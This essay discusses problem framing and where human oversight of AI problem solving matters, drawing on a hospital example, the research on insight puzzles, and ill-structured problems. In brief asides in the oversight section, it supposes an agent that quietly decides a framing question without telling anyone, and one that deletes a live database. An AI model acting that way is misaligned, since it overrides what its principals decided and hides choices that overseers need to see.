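# Problem framing and human oversight of AI problem solving

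## What problem framing is and what the claim about oversight says

Problem framing is deciding what the problem is, before or while looking for a solution. The philosopher Donald Schön, on whom much of the design literature draws, held that practitioners have to construct problems from the situations they meet rather than receive them ready-made. Designers, engineers, doctors and managers all do this, often without noticing, because a request usually seems to come with the problem already defined.

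As people hand more problem solving to AI systems, they have to decide where to focus their own attention. A common answer is on how the problem is framed, because a system can solve the wrong problem well. That answer combines several claims, about how much harm errors do, how easily they are detected and what people are good at, and each could be false.

A problem frame is a working answer to four questions: what is wanted, what may be changed, what is fixed, and which facts matter. People revise it as they go. In *Beyond Problem Solving* (2025), a paper on data visualisation design, framing covers both the first statement of a problem and later judgements about what to emphasise, what to leave out and which stakeholders come first.

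*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) explains reframing with a stock example from design. Employees complain that the lifts in their building are slow, but running them faster would be unsafe. A designer who aims for a faster lift is stuck, but one who aims for a less frustrating wait can change the waiting area, which may resolve the complaint. Shin and colleagues add that people often mistake reframing for rephrasing. "Journey times between floors are excessive" restates the original problem in more formal language. Moving to the waiting area creates a new problem, and it resembles what psychologists call restructuring, a change in how a solver represents a puzzle that makes different moves available.

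### An invented example

In an invented example, a hospital asks an AI system to cut waiting in its emergency department. Patients there wait an average of 60 minutes before a clinician first sees them, and they leave for home or a ward bed six hours after arriving. "Waiting" could mean either period, so the request fits two quite different frames.

| | Goal: time until first seen | Goal: total stay |
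|---|---|---|
| What is wanted | A shorter wait for the first clinician | A shorter time from arrival to departure |
| What may be changed | Emergency rotas, the order of triage | Ward rounds, discharge paperwork, pharmacy hours |
| What is fixed | Everything on the wards | The number of beds, the medical standard for discharge |
| Which facts matter | When patients arrive, who is on shift | When ward beds come free, and what holds them up |

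If the goal is to shorten the time until patients are first seen, the system moves a doctor to the front door and redraws the rota. The wait falls from 60 to 30 minutes, but the total stay remains six hours. No ward beds are free, so patients spend the half hour they gained at the door on a trolley later. If the goal is to shorten the total stay, almost all of the work happens on the wards, where staff try to discharge patients earlier in the day to free beds.

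Both solutions are sound, and neither frame is wrong in itself. A patient with a stroke needs a clinician quickly, even if no bed is free, so a hospital worried about strokes might well prefer the shorter first wait. But if the hospital wanted to get people out of its corridors, the new rota results from a framing error, a fault in the frame that leads to a sound solution to the wrong problem. Some writers call this a Type III error.

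The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many of them write out intermediate steps before they answer. People can read this text, called a reasoning trace, but it may not include everything that shaped the answer. An agent is an AI system, today usually built around a language model, that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Given the hospital's request, an agent might query the admissions database, build a simulation of the department, test several hundred rotas on it and return the best one before anyone has asked which wait the hospital meant.

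### Four neighbours of framing

The word "frame" has other meanings in psychology and in AI, and people often confuse framing with two closely related everyday activities.

In psychology, the framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by wording alone. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die of it, and the patient gets the same information either way. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) that such rewording can reverse preferences in choices about money, both hypothetical and real, and in questions about the loss of human lives. Language models show the effect too. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models equivalent gain and loss wordings of high-stakes questions, and the category of advice changed in 32.4%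 of complete groups. Most of the changes involved uncertainty, and few were outright reversals. More information doesn't reliably remove the effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could choose which of seven information cards to read before picking a safe or a risky option. Access to the cards narrowed the gap in choices between wordings in most models but rarely brought it under the study's threshold of 10 points, and in two models the gap was larger when they were allowed to read more cards.

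In all these experiments, the answer changes even though the problem stays the same, which is a fault. But when the hospital switches its measure from time until first seen to total stay, the problem changes, so the answer should change too.

The frame problem in AI is older and more technical. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed it in 1969 for programs that reason in formal logic. They asked how a programmer can describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One rule says that painting an object changes its colour, and another says that moving it changes its position. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, the two rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because nothing rules out that moving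 it changed its colour. The programmer can add a rule for each property that an action doesn't change, but with M actions and N properties that takes nearly M × N extra rules. Researchers eventually found workable ways to let a program assume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

Philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor used the frame problem to ask a wider question about how any reasoner tells which facts are relevant. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it gains something to pour into and leaves a bare patch of shelf. The first fact matters if its job is to make tea, and the second if its job is to clean the cupboard. The logical puzzle about painted objects has no bearing on whether a hospital should count minutes to the first clinician, but the wider question does relate to problem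 framing, because which facts matter is one of the four parts of a problem frame.

Problem selection is choosing which problem to work on. The hospital's board selects a problem when it decides to tackle emergency waiting this year and leave infections for the next. Framing starts after that choice. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, has a scale that helps separate the two. At the lowest level, a person gives the system a target so specific that only the solving remains. At the middle level, the person supplies a domain, a broad objective or an opening question, and the system proposes a reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research. At the top level, the system identifies the question itself from broad guidance about the domain and explains why it is new and significant. Restating the person's problem, or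 producing a close variant of it, doesn't count as originating one. So at the middle level, a person can select the problem while the AI system does a good part of the framing.

Popular versions of the claim about oversight don't clearly separate choosing a problem from framing it. The World Economic Forum's *Forget problem-solving. In the age of AI, it's problem-finding that counts* (2023) is an early example. In *The Agent-Era Career*, Osmani (2026) argues that the lasting human role is to choose what to build and judge whether it is good. That may be right, but evidence that people choose better projects than AI systems do would not show that they also frame the chosen project better.

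Writing a specification is the last neighbour of problem framing, and in practice the closest. A specification states what a solution must do, precisely enough for someone to build or test against it. "A clinician sees 95% of patients within 30 minutes" is a clear specification, but it would serve the hospital badly if the aim was shorter stays. Fischer's 2026 workshop paper, *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age*, gives a real case. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, new requirements for airliners called for cockpit doors that resist bullets and blasts, stay locked in flight, and have locks that only people inside the cockpit can control. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The lock worked as specified, and Fischer puts the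 fault in the frame, which was to keep intruders out, when the aim should have been safe control of the cockpit whoever was in it.

Framing and specifying help each other, since defining "seen by a clinician" may prompt someone to ask whether being seen is the point. In a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan groups understanding what customers need, writing the specification and planning into one "decide" layer of software work. That grouping fairly describes how engineers spend their days, but it is too coarse for asking which of those activities most needs a person.

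### Where a person can step in

Oversight, in the broad sense, is human work that directs, checks or corrects what an AI system does. A person can do it at four points. At the frame, a hospital manager decides which wait to shorten and whether the wards can be changed. At the plan, someone reads the agent's proposal and objects, say, that it uses admissions data from a holiday week. During execution, a person watches the agent's actions or its reasoning trace and stops it before it overwrites the live rota. At the result, a reviewer tests the new rota, or looks at the department's figures a month later. These points don't always come in this order, because an agent halfway through its work can decide a framing question that nobody raised at the start, without telling anyone.

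Much of the writing on oversight is about execution. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, defines oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, "typically at runtime", to mitigate risk. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg told the same seminar that humans can also be involved at design time or in later inspection, but that the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use, by someone able to stop the system or override its output. That duty covers little of what a manager does when she spends a morning working out what the hospital wants. Anyone who holds that oversight matters most when the problem is being framed is therefore asking people to move effort away from the stage where the law now puts it.

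Oversight takes more than being present at a given point. Langer and colleagues include a proposal that an overseer needs sufficient control over the system and its effects, suitable access to what is going on, and fitting intentions. When the problem is being framed, control means the authority to change the goal, which a junior analyst typing the request may not have. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes how current practice puts users of agents in this position. It treats them as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise, and they take the blame for failures that began elsewhere.

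*Atria Dawn* (2026) includes a survey of people doing AI-assisted work, with separate questions about who proposed an option and who selected it. In this sample, people made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope, 85.5% of those about methods or parameters, and 81.9% of those about acceptance criteria, the tests a result has to pass. For methods, the most common pattern was that the AI system proposed and a person selected, at 55.4%. These percentages don't measure how carefully people examined the options before choosing.

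### The claim as an argument

Most of those who put framing first are giving advice about careers or business. Choudary and Van Alstyne (2025), in *As Answers Get Cheaper, Questions Grow Dearer*, argue that abundant machine answers shift power to whoever asks better questions. emlyon business school's *The Reasoning Edge* has it that the most expensive professional mistakes are "right answers to wrong questions". These are claims about where human work will keep its value, and a claim about oversight needs more than that, because it concerns where human attention prevents the most harm. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

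1. A framing error costs more than a later error, because later work inherits it.
2. Later checks seldom catch a framing error.
3. People frame problems better than AI systems do, or bring something to framing that the systems lack.
4. People can recognise a bad frame at reasonable cost.

Therefore human oversight matters most at the frame.

The hospital example illustrates inherited cost. Once the goal is to reduce the time until patients are first seen, the data, the simulation, the rota and the staff training all serve that goal, and changing it wastes most of that work. Fischer uses software engineering's terms "upstream" and "downstream" to make theP point that a formally correct program is worthless, and may do harm, if the frame upstream of it is wrong. The premise would be false if redoing the later work took very little effort. An agent that can rebuild the whole rota model overnight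 makes a wrong frame easier to correct, at least until the hospital acts on it. The premise would also be false if errors of execution routinely did as much damage as wrong frames, as when an agent with a good goal deletes a live database.

Later checks may miss a framing error because people usually derive the checks from the frame. A reviewer who asks whether patients now see a clinician within 30 minutes will find that they do. Fischer argues, but offers no measurements to show, that AI will make this worse, with systems solving the wrong problems correctly while the mismatch becomes harder to detect. A record of framing errors would refute the premise if it showed that ordinary reviews of plans and results caught most of the errors early enough to matter. Reviews could plausibly do this, since the total stay may appear on the same screen as the first wait, and nurses can see that the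 corridor is still full.

The premise about human framing contains two claims, joined by "or", that need different evidence. The first is that people frame problems more skillfully than AI systems. It would be false if AI systems, given the same information as people, produced frames that led to outcomes as good or better. The second is that people contribute something besides skill, such as knowledge that no record holds (the ward sister will never agree to earlier rounds) or the standing to decide what their own hospital is for. The part about knowledge would be false if people could write down what they know once and leave the system to use it. No test of framing ability could refute the part about standing, because it concerns who has the right to choose. The cockpit doors are an awkward example for an argument based on skill alone, since people set that frame. Fischer suggests that expert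 committees of the time had too little expertise in aviation psychology, and that a present-day language model, drawing on past cases of pilot suicide, might have widened their view.

Someone might be able to recognise a bad frame without being able to produce a good one. The premise that people can recognise bad frames with reasonable effort would be false if reviewers, shown sound and faulty frames before the results came in, could not tell them apart. It would also be false if they needed weeks of study to prevent errors too small to justify that effort, or rejected so many good frames that the work stalled. Hindsight can make faulty frames seem easier to recognise than they were. We can now see what the rules for cockpit doors left out, and Fischer himself asks whether such stories rely on hindsight and provide no foresight.

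The conclusion depends on some premises more than others. If framing errors are costly and go unnoticed, but people cannot spot them either, then the trouble starts with the frame and human review of it is still a poor remedy. If people are mediocre framers but good judges of frames, much of the conclusion would survive, because an AI system could propose the frame and a person could check it. Justifying the word "most" also requires a comparison with what the same hours of human attention would prevent at the plan, during execution or at the result, and none of the four premises supplies one.

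## How a change of representation solves an insight problem

Insight problems let psychologists study bad frames on a small scale in the laboratory. They are puzzles that most people can solve only after they start thinking about them in a different way. The puzzles are artificial, but researchers can watch someone work from a wrong view of the problem, get stuck and sometimes get out again, and can ask along the way whether the person knows that anything is wrong. The results are useful evidence on whether people can recognise a bad frame with reasonable effort.

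Most of this research uses the vocabulary of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who from the late 1950s described problem solving as search. A solver's representation of a problem consists of objects, relations between them, permitted moves and a goal. The problem space is the set of states the solver can reach from the start by permitted moves. If that space contains no solution, more searching won't help, and the solver needs to change the representation, which is called restructuring.

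A representation is narrower than a frame, because the goal of an insight problem is usually given. Insight problems mostly test two other parts of a frame: what may be changed and which facts matter.

### The mutilated checkerboard

An ordinary checkerboard has 64 squares. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares leaves 62. A domino covers two neighbouring squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining squares?

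The numbers fit (31 × 2 = 62), so most people start laying dominoes. They might get 30 down, find that the last two squares don't touch, and then have the same problem with another arrangement. A failed attempt doesn't show that the next one will fail, and there are far too many arrangements to try by hand. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied the puzzle in *In Search of Insight* (1990). Their computer program laid more than 750,000 dominoes before ruling out every possibility. They also describe a graduate student who worked on the puzzle for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

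The colours of the squares give a short proof that the dominoes cannot cover the board. If the rows and columns are numbered from 1 to 8, a square can be called white when its row and column numbers add up to an even number and black when they add up to an odd one. The missing corners are at row 1, column 1 and at row 8, column 8. Their sums are 2 and 16, so both are white, leaving 32 black squares and 30 white ones. Moving to a neighbouring square changes the sum by one, so every domino covers one black square and one white. Thirty-one dominoes would need 31 squares of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

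Someone laying dominoes treats each square as a place to put half a domino, and every move is a placement. Counting colours instead makes a square's position irrelevant and reduces the problem to comparing two totals. This comparison shows that no covering is possible, which someone placing dominoes could not conclude from having failed to find one so far.

Although unequal colour totals rule out a covering, equal totals don't guarantee one. Suppose a full board loses the two squares that share an edge with one corner square, and two squares of the corner's colour elsewhere. There are now 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner square because both its neighbours are gone.

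The choice of representation also affects how hard the puzzle is for machines. John McCarthy, who helped pose the frame problem, proposed the board in 1964 as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. In his logical notation, a standard proof method called resolution needs exponentially more steps as the board grows. Proof assistants that can express the colour argument handle the puzzle directly.

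Kaplan and Simon wanted to know what leads people to think of the colours. They gave each person one of four boards: a blank one, one with squares in two colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and one with the words "bread" and "butter". When someone seemed stuck, the experimenter gave a hint. People with the blank board needed about three hints on average, while people with the bread-and-butter board needed about one and finished roughly twice as fast. The other two groups fell in between. A likely reason is that people take the colours of a checkerboard for decoration, but wonder why the word "butter" is on a square.

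Kaplan and Simon concluded that restructuring is a kind of search through possible representations instead of possible domino placements. Noticing what stayed the same across failed attempts helped solvers find the key fact, which is that whenever 30 dominoes are down, the two squares left over are black.

Knowledge can help in the same way as the labels. Chess players did better than other people on the mutilated checkerboard in *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), though they reported a weaker "Aha!" when they solved it. They had no such advantage on a puzzle about eight coins, where knowing chess doesn't help. So they did better on the checkerboard because they had the right fact readily available. In other cases expertise gets in the way, because a familiar method keeps people from seeing a better one. Psychologists call this tendency mental set.

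### Relaxing constraints and breaking up chunks

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson argues that some facts are hard to notice, and some moves hard to think of, because people base their first representation of a problem on past experience, and sometimes on the wrong experience. *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) developed this idea into a theory with two mechanisms and tested it in four experiments.

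In their theory, a constraint is knowledge about what counts as a solution. People normally open doors without damaging them, so they look for a key when a door is locked. In an emergency, they may drop that constraint and look for an axe. If a solver's constraints exclude every solution to a puzzle, the solver tries familiar approaches, fails and reaches an impasse, not knowing what to do next. Continued failure can lead the solver to relax a constraint, which makes new moves available. If one of them solves the puzzle in a step or two, the answer seems to come all at once.

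The other mechanism is breaking a chunk into its parts, which can end an impasse. A chunk is a group of features that people have learned through practice to see as a single unit. Readers of Roman numerals see VII as seven, but they can also easily see the V and two I's in it. Knoblich and colleagues call this a loose chunk because its parts mean something on their own. A V is a tight chunk because its two slanted lines mean nothing separately. Knoblich and colleagues don't claim that people use either mechanism deliberately.

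The puzzles are false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver has to make the equation true by moving one stick, without throwing any away.

| Type | False equation | Solution | What the solver has to realise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | A stick can move from one number to another |
| B | I = II + II | I = III − II | A plus sign can lose a stick and become a minus sign |
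| C | III = III + III | III = III = III | A plus sign can become an equals sign, and the result still counts as an equation |
| D | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | An X is two sticks, and sliding one of them makes a V |

None of these moves is allowed in school arithmetic. Knoblich and colleagues predicted that people would give up a constraint on a single number (type A) most easily, one on plus and minus signs (type B) less easily, and one on the form of a whole equation (type C) least easily. Type D involves the same constraint as type A, but the solver has to break up a tight chunk, so D should also be harder than A.

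Twenty students in Hamburg worked through two sets of six puzzles, with five minutes per puzzle. On the first set, the median time was 40 seconds for type A, 155 seconds for type B and 140 seconds for type D. The median for type C was the full five minutes, because more than half of the students ran out of time. The order was the same for 38 people in Munich, who solved different versions of the puzzles, and for 78 students in Chicago, who were less used to Roman numerals. The Chicago students solved 96% of the type A puzzles and 90% of type B, but their median time for both C and D was the time limit.

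In Hamburg, the differences almost vanished on the second set. Type C, which had been the hardest, now took a median of 10 seconds. This is less impressive given that the experimenters told students the answer whenever they ran out of time. In the Chicago experiment, some students saw the same puzzles again and others saw different numerals in a different order, yet all four groups solved between 95% and 99% of the second set, so they had learned more than particular answers. It is harder to say whether someone who has learned that a plus sign can become an equals sign has relaxed a constraint or picked up a trick, and there may be little difference between the two.

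The last experiment gives the theory its best support. One group of the 34 students began with double equations such as VI = III = III, which they could fix by turning the second equals sign into a plus. All of them succeeded. They later solved ordinary type C puzzles in a median of 11 seconds, compared with 175 seconds for students who began with type C. A double equation did little to make type D easier at first, with 69% of students solving the double form and 61% the ordinary one. If people found these puzzles hard for some general reason, such as unfamiliarity with matchsticks, a double equation should have helped with both types or with neither.

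Knoblich and colleagues admit that they have no independent evidence that people store arithmetic as constraints. They inferred the constraints from the solutions. Type C also has another possible explanation. A student might think of III = III = III but reject it because they are unsure whether it counts as a proper answer. In ordinary work, a person could resolve that uncertainty by asking what the task permits.

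### The nine-dot problem and rival explanations

The nine-dot problem has produced more disagreement. Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the solver has to draw four connected straight lines through all of them without lifting the pencil. In the solution, the first line runs from the top-left dot along the top row to a point beyond the last dot. The second goes back diagonally through two dots to a point below the left-hand column. The third goes up that column to the top-left dot, and the fourth runs diagonally to the bottom-right dot.

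The traditional explanation is that people assume they must stay inside the square. In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba tested this by telling people that they had to draw outside the square. People did so, but most still failed, which suggests that the assumption was not the only difficulty.

Weisberg took this as evidence that insight is ordinary thinking. On his view, people apply what they know, find out where it fails and adjust, without any special process that reorganises the problem. Solving the nine-dot problem then takes detailed knowledge of how such lines can run. Knoblich and colleagues reply that a gradual reworking of past experience may describe an artist or scientist who revises something for months, but not a student who moves one matchstick after two minutes. They add that it doesn't explain why some one-move puzzles take so much longer than others. Their reply is a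 stronger objection to the claim that the process is gradual than to the claim that it is ordinary, because giving up an assumption after repeated failure could well be ordinary thinking even if it happens quickly.

James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle (2001), in *Information Processing and Insight*, offer an explanation that needs no hidden assumption about the square. They propose that people draw each line through as many dots as they can and monitor their progress by comparing the dots left with the lines left. A first line along the top row takes three dots and leaves six for three lines, or two per line. A line down the right side takes two more, and a line back along the bottom takes another two, so the solver has kept up the required rate. Two dots remain, but the last line can reach only one of them.

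On this account, the nine-dot problem is hard because the usual approach appears to work until the end. People look for other kinds of line only when they see that they aren't covering dots fast enough, and those who can plan several lines ahead see this sooner.

MacGregor and colleagues tested this by drawing the first line for people. One group got a horizontal line that extended beyond the square, which showed that leaving the square is allowed. Another got a diagonal that stayed inside. Roughly half of the diagonal group solved the puzzle, compared with roughly a third of the horizontal group. If the assumption about the square were the main obstacle, the horizontal group should have done better. After the diagonal, people who stay inside the square can take two dots with the next line but only one with the line after that, so they run into trouble one line earlier than they would after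 the horizontal line.

Trina Kershaw and Ohlsson then argued, in *Multiple Causes of Difficulty in Insight* (2004), that it had been a mistake to look for a single cause. People perceive the dots as a square. Their experience of joining dots leads them to turn only at dots, whereas the solution has two turns where there is no dot. Four lines are also a lot to plan in one's head. A hint about one of these obstacles leaves the others in place, so it does little. This explains Weisberg and Alba's result while keeping the idea that representations change. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports a similar result for another matchstick puzzle. Among 168 participants, separate hints about where to search and about how to represent the problem had little effect on how many solved it.

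Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of puzzle. A matchstick equation takes one move, so there is no partial progress to monitor, and MacGregor and colleagues' account can't by itself explain why type C is harder than type A. It works well for the nine-dot problem, which takes four lines. *What makes an insight problem?* classifies matchstick puzzles as pure insight problems and the nine-dot problem as a hybrid. The two accounts are largely compatible, since MacGregor and colleagues' is about what makes people abandon an approach and the other is about what changes when they do.

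Pointing out a false assumption in how someone has framed a problem may not be enough for them to solve it, because they still have to find a solution that doesn't rely on that assumption.

### Whether solvers can tell that their representation is wrong

In *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (1987), Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate their "warmth", or how close they felt to a solution, every 15 seconds as they worked. The ratings climbed steadily on algebra problems, but on insight problems they stayed low until shortly before the answer came and then jumped. People could also predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight problems, and they did much worse on the insight problems than they expected.

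Metcalfe's earlier paper, *Premonitions of Insight Predict Impending Error* (1986), reports a more worrying result. People who felt they were getting steadily closer to solving an insight problem were more likely to be about to give a wrong answer. Someone with a wrong representation can make real progress within it, and so feel that they are approaching the solution.

These results count against the strongest form of Weisberg's view, since we might expect a solver who reached the answer by ordinary steps to notice them. He could reply that people make progress without feeling it. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks also found that asking people to put their thoughts into words made them worse at insight problems but not at other problems, which suggests that part of the process of solving insight problems is hard to describe.

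A person who is stuck may have the wrong representation, or may have the right one and need to work longer. These are especially hard to tell apart in the mutilated checkerboard problem, because a person who has placed 30 of the 31 dominoes seems to be almost finished.

How a person reaches an answer gives some indication of whether it is right. Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016), in *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often than Analytic Solutions*, gave people word and picture puzzles with a time limit and asked whether each answer had come suddenly or step by step. On word puzzles, 94% of the sudden answers were right, against 78% of the step-by-step ones. On picture puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%. Some of this gap probably comes from guessing. When time is running out, a person working step by step has a partial answer to offer, while a person waiting for an idea has none.

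The feeling of insight can mislead. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed 300 people factual claims in which one word was an anagram. People rated the claims, including false ones, as truer when they had solved the anagram, especially if they had felt an "Aha!". Their satisfaction at solving it carried over to the claim, even though solving it was no evidence that the claim was true. In *Eliciting False Insights with Semantic Priming* (2022), Hilary Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues used lists of related words to lead people towards wrong solutions to anagrams. False insights were fairly common, though they felt weaker than correct ones.

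A sudden answer to a puzzle is more likely to be right than most answers, but the feeling that comes with it can't replace a check. Someone solving an anagram can check the answer quickly by comparing letters. A manager who suddenly concludes that the hospital's trouble is all at the entrance may feel just as certain but has no such quick check.

Researchers in Newell and Simon's tradition used to infer people's strategies from what they said as they worked. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, argues that the method declined partly because it had no systematic way to combine data from many people. Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, used software to combine such data from 189 people, who each talked through five matchstick equations. A speech recogniser transcribed their speech, and a language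 model labelled each remark, for example as proposing a move, evaluating one or naming the type of problem.

One group got five equations that needed the same kind of move, and the other got five that needed different kinds. People had four minutes for each equation. Unlike Knoblich and colleagues, Nasvytis and Fan didn't reveal the answer when time ran out, so any improvement had to come from the participants themselves. Participants solved 47.5% of the equations overall, including 80.7% of the easiest kind (like type A) and 19.2% of the kind with two equals signs. Estimated accuracy rose from 32% on the first equation to 75% on the fifth in the group that needed the same kind of move each time, and stayed between 32% and 39% in the other group.

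After a first success, people in the group with repeated moves solved 83.7% of the remaining equations, against 44.0% in the other group. That comparison probably overstates the effect of insight, because someone whose five equations were all of the easiest kind was likely to succeed early and then had only easy ones left. The rise across trials is better evidence, because each person in the repeated-moves group faced the same kind of puzzle throughout.

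On their first successful attempt, people talked for more of the time and considered about two fewer moves than on earlier, failed attempts. Those who kept meeting the same kind of puzzle also began to say what kind it was, although these remarks rose only from 0.3% to 2.1% of their speech. A statistical classifier could tell successful attempts from failed ones with 71.7% accuracy, based on what people said.

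None of this is a warning that a representation is wrong. A successful attempt includes the person stating the right move and checking it, so part of what the classifier detected may be people announcing the answer. Nasvytis and Fan also treat the first success as a sign of restructuring without measuring restructuring directly. But their result suggests that people find it easier to describe a good representation after using it than to say what is wrong with a bad one while they are stuck.

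### When a new representation repays its cost

A person who is stuck has to decide whether to carry on or look for another way to see the problem. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, treats this as a comparison of costs. Looking for a new representation is worthwhile when:

*expected cost of finding it + expected cost of solving the problem with it < expected cost of solving the problem with the present one*

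The effort of solving a problem can be measured in time, the number of operations, or the strain on memory. Suppose a mathematician expects her present method to take another ten hours. She should look for a better one if she could find it in three hours and finish in one more, but not if finding it would take twelve, unless she expects to use it again. John Napier published his logarithms in 1614, after complaining of the tedium of long multiplications. They turned multiplication into addition. Developing them would have been far too much trouble for one calculation, but it was worthwhile because they could be used for a great many.

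Solvers don't know these costs in advance. In Aenugu's account, they estimate them from the return on their effort, which is the progress each step brings divided by the effort it takes. When the return stays low for a while, they have hit a bottleneck and should consider a change. On this view, boredom and frustration are useful because they push people to stop repeating themselves.

Aenugu supports this with episodes from the history of mathematics, but these examples are somewhat biased in the theory's favor. Logarithms are famous because they worked, and the historical record mostly omits people who abandoned a usable method for a new idea that led nowhere. Aenugu also deliberately leaves open where new representations come from, and it is hard to estimate how much effort it will take to find a representation without knowing what it is.

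The estimate of progress is the weakest part. Metcalfe and Wiebe's participants could follow their progress on algebra but not on insight problems, where the decision to change representation matters most. On the mutilated checkerboard, each attempt goes well for the first 30 dominoes. Solvers can see that their efforts are achieving little only by comparing a series of attempts, much as Kaplan and Simon's more successful solvers did.

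The inequality implies that a machine has less reason to stop and rethink a problem when searching takes little computation. A program that can try 750,000 placements in a moment has little to gain from noticing the colours. Likewise, the agent that tests several hundred rotas for the hospital uses so little computation that nothing in its search would prompt it to ask which wait the hospital meant. Aenugu conjectures that giving AI systems more human-like limits might help them find useful abstractions.

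### How the puzzles differ from the hospital's problem

Each of these puzzles has one known answer, or one kind of answer, so researchers can say which representation is right and score people against it. The hospital can't work out which of its two waits it should shorten by a method like counting colours.

Researchers also pick the puzzles because the obvious approach fails, so a person who gives up the first representation is always right to do so. The results therefore don't show how often people would abandon a good representation if someone encouraged them to doubt it. Tests that give similar puzzles to language models have the same limitation.

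The most important difference is that a wrong representation of a puzzle usually leaves the solver stuck, with dominoes that don't fit or a last dot uncrossed. All the accounts of restructuring, from Ohlsson's to Aenugu's, start from some failure of this kind. A framing error needn't cause one, as in the hospital example, where the new rota does shorten the first wait and nobody working on it gets stuck.

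## Problems whose goal and limits are not given

The hospital asked for shorter waits but did not specify which wait, what the staff could change or how to tell when the job was done. Such a problem is ill structured, which means that its goal, limits or test of success are incomplete at the start. An insight problem, by contrast, comes with its goal.

The psychologist Walter Reitman gave the first long account of these ill-structured problems in the 1960s, using the example of composing a fugue. The composer starts out knowing little except that the piece has to be a fugue. Reitman called this requirement an open constraint, because the composer has to fill in the details, and each choice then limits the next. Voss (1990), in *Das Lösen schlecht strukturierter Probleme*, a review of the research, gives "solve the drug problem" as a task with even less structure, since nobody has said what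 a solution would look like. People fill in open constraints in different ways, so Reitman thought one could never count on everyone accepting a solution to an ill-structured problem.

### Simon's architect

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asked whether computers could tackle such problems with existing methods. He began by describing a perfectly well-structured problem. There would be a mechanical test for any proposed solution. The solver could represent the start, the goal, every state in between, every move and anything it might learn along the way. If the problem involved the physical world, the solver could predict exactly what each action would do. All of this would take a practical amount of computing.

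Hardly any problems are well structured. Choosing a single chess move comes close, if the player accepts whichever move scores best on some rough measure. Playing a whole game is ill structured, because players can't take moves back and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. On a strict reading, even a proof in formal logic is ill structured if the solver may bring in ideas from outside the original notation, as people do when they use the colours of the squares to solve the mutilated checkerboard problem. Simon thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, just ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver.

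Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions some rooms and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Nobody could list every possible structure and material in advance, from geodesic domes to walls of ice or camel hide. The architect also can't predict exactly how the building will behave. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though Wright presumably didn't intend them to.

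The architect starts by breaking the job into parts. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs utilities, and the utilities include heating. The architect then remembers, or finds in a handbook, that the heating should keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Now the architect has a fairly clear task, which is to find a fuel and a way of distributing heat that will meet those figures. Simon describes the problem as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large".

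Simon also warns that a later decision can undo an earlier one without the architect noticing, and that some requirements may never come to mind. The order of work matters too, since an architect who draws the façade first will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms, even if neither decided on a style.

Simon concluded that ill-structured problems need no special kind of thinking. An ordinary problem solver works on whatever part is in front of it, while a large memory keeps supplying new requirements and options. An agent that searches the hospital's files as it works is organised in much the same way. Simon held that real problem solving continues after somebody has given the problem a structure. Otherwise, he and Newell had argued, a person who faced a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem. But Simon granted that much of the effort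 goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

### Wicked problems

In the same year, the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that social policy deals with "wicked" problems, meaning tricky rather than evil. They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves.

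Poverty is one of their examples. If people are poor because the regional economy is weak, the remedy is to strengthen the economy. If they are poor because they lack skills, the remedy is training, and if poor health keeps them out of work, it may be clinics. The way planners state the problem therefore largely determines which solution they choose.

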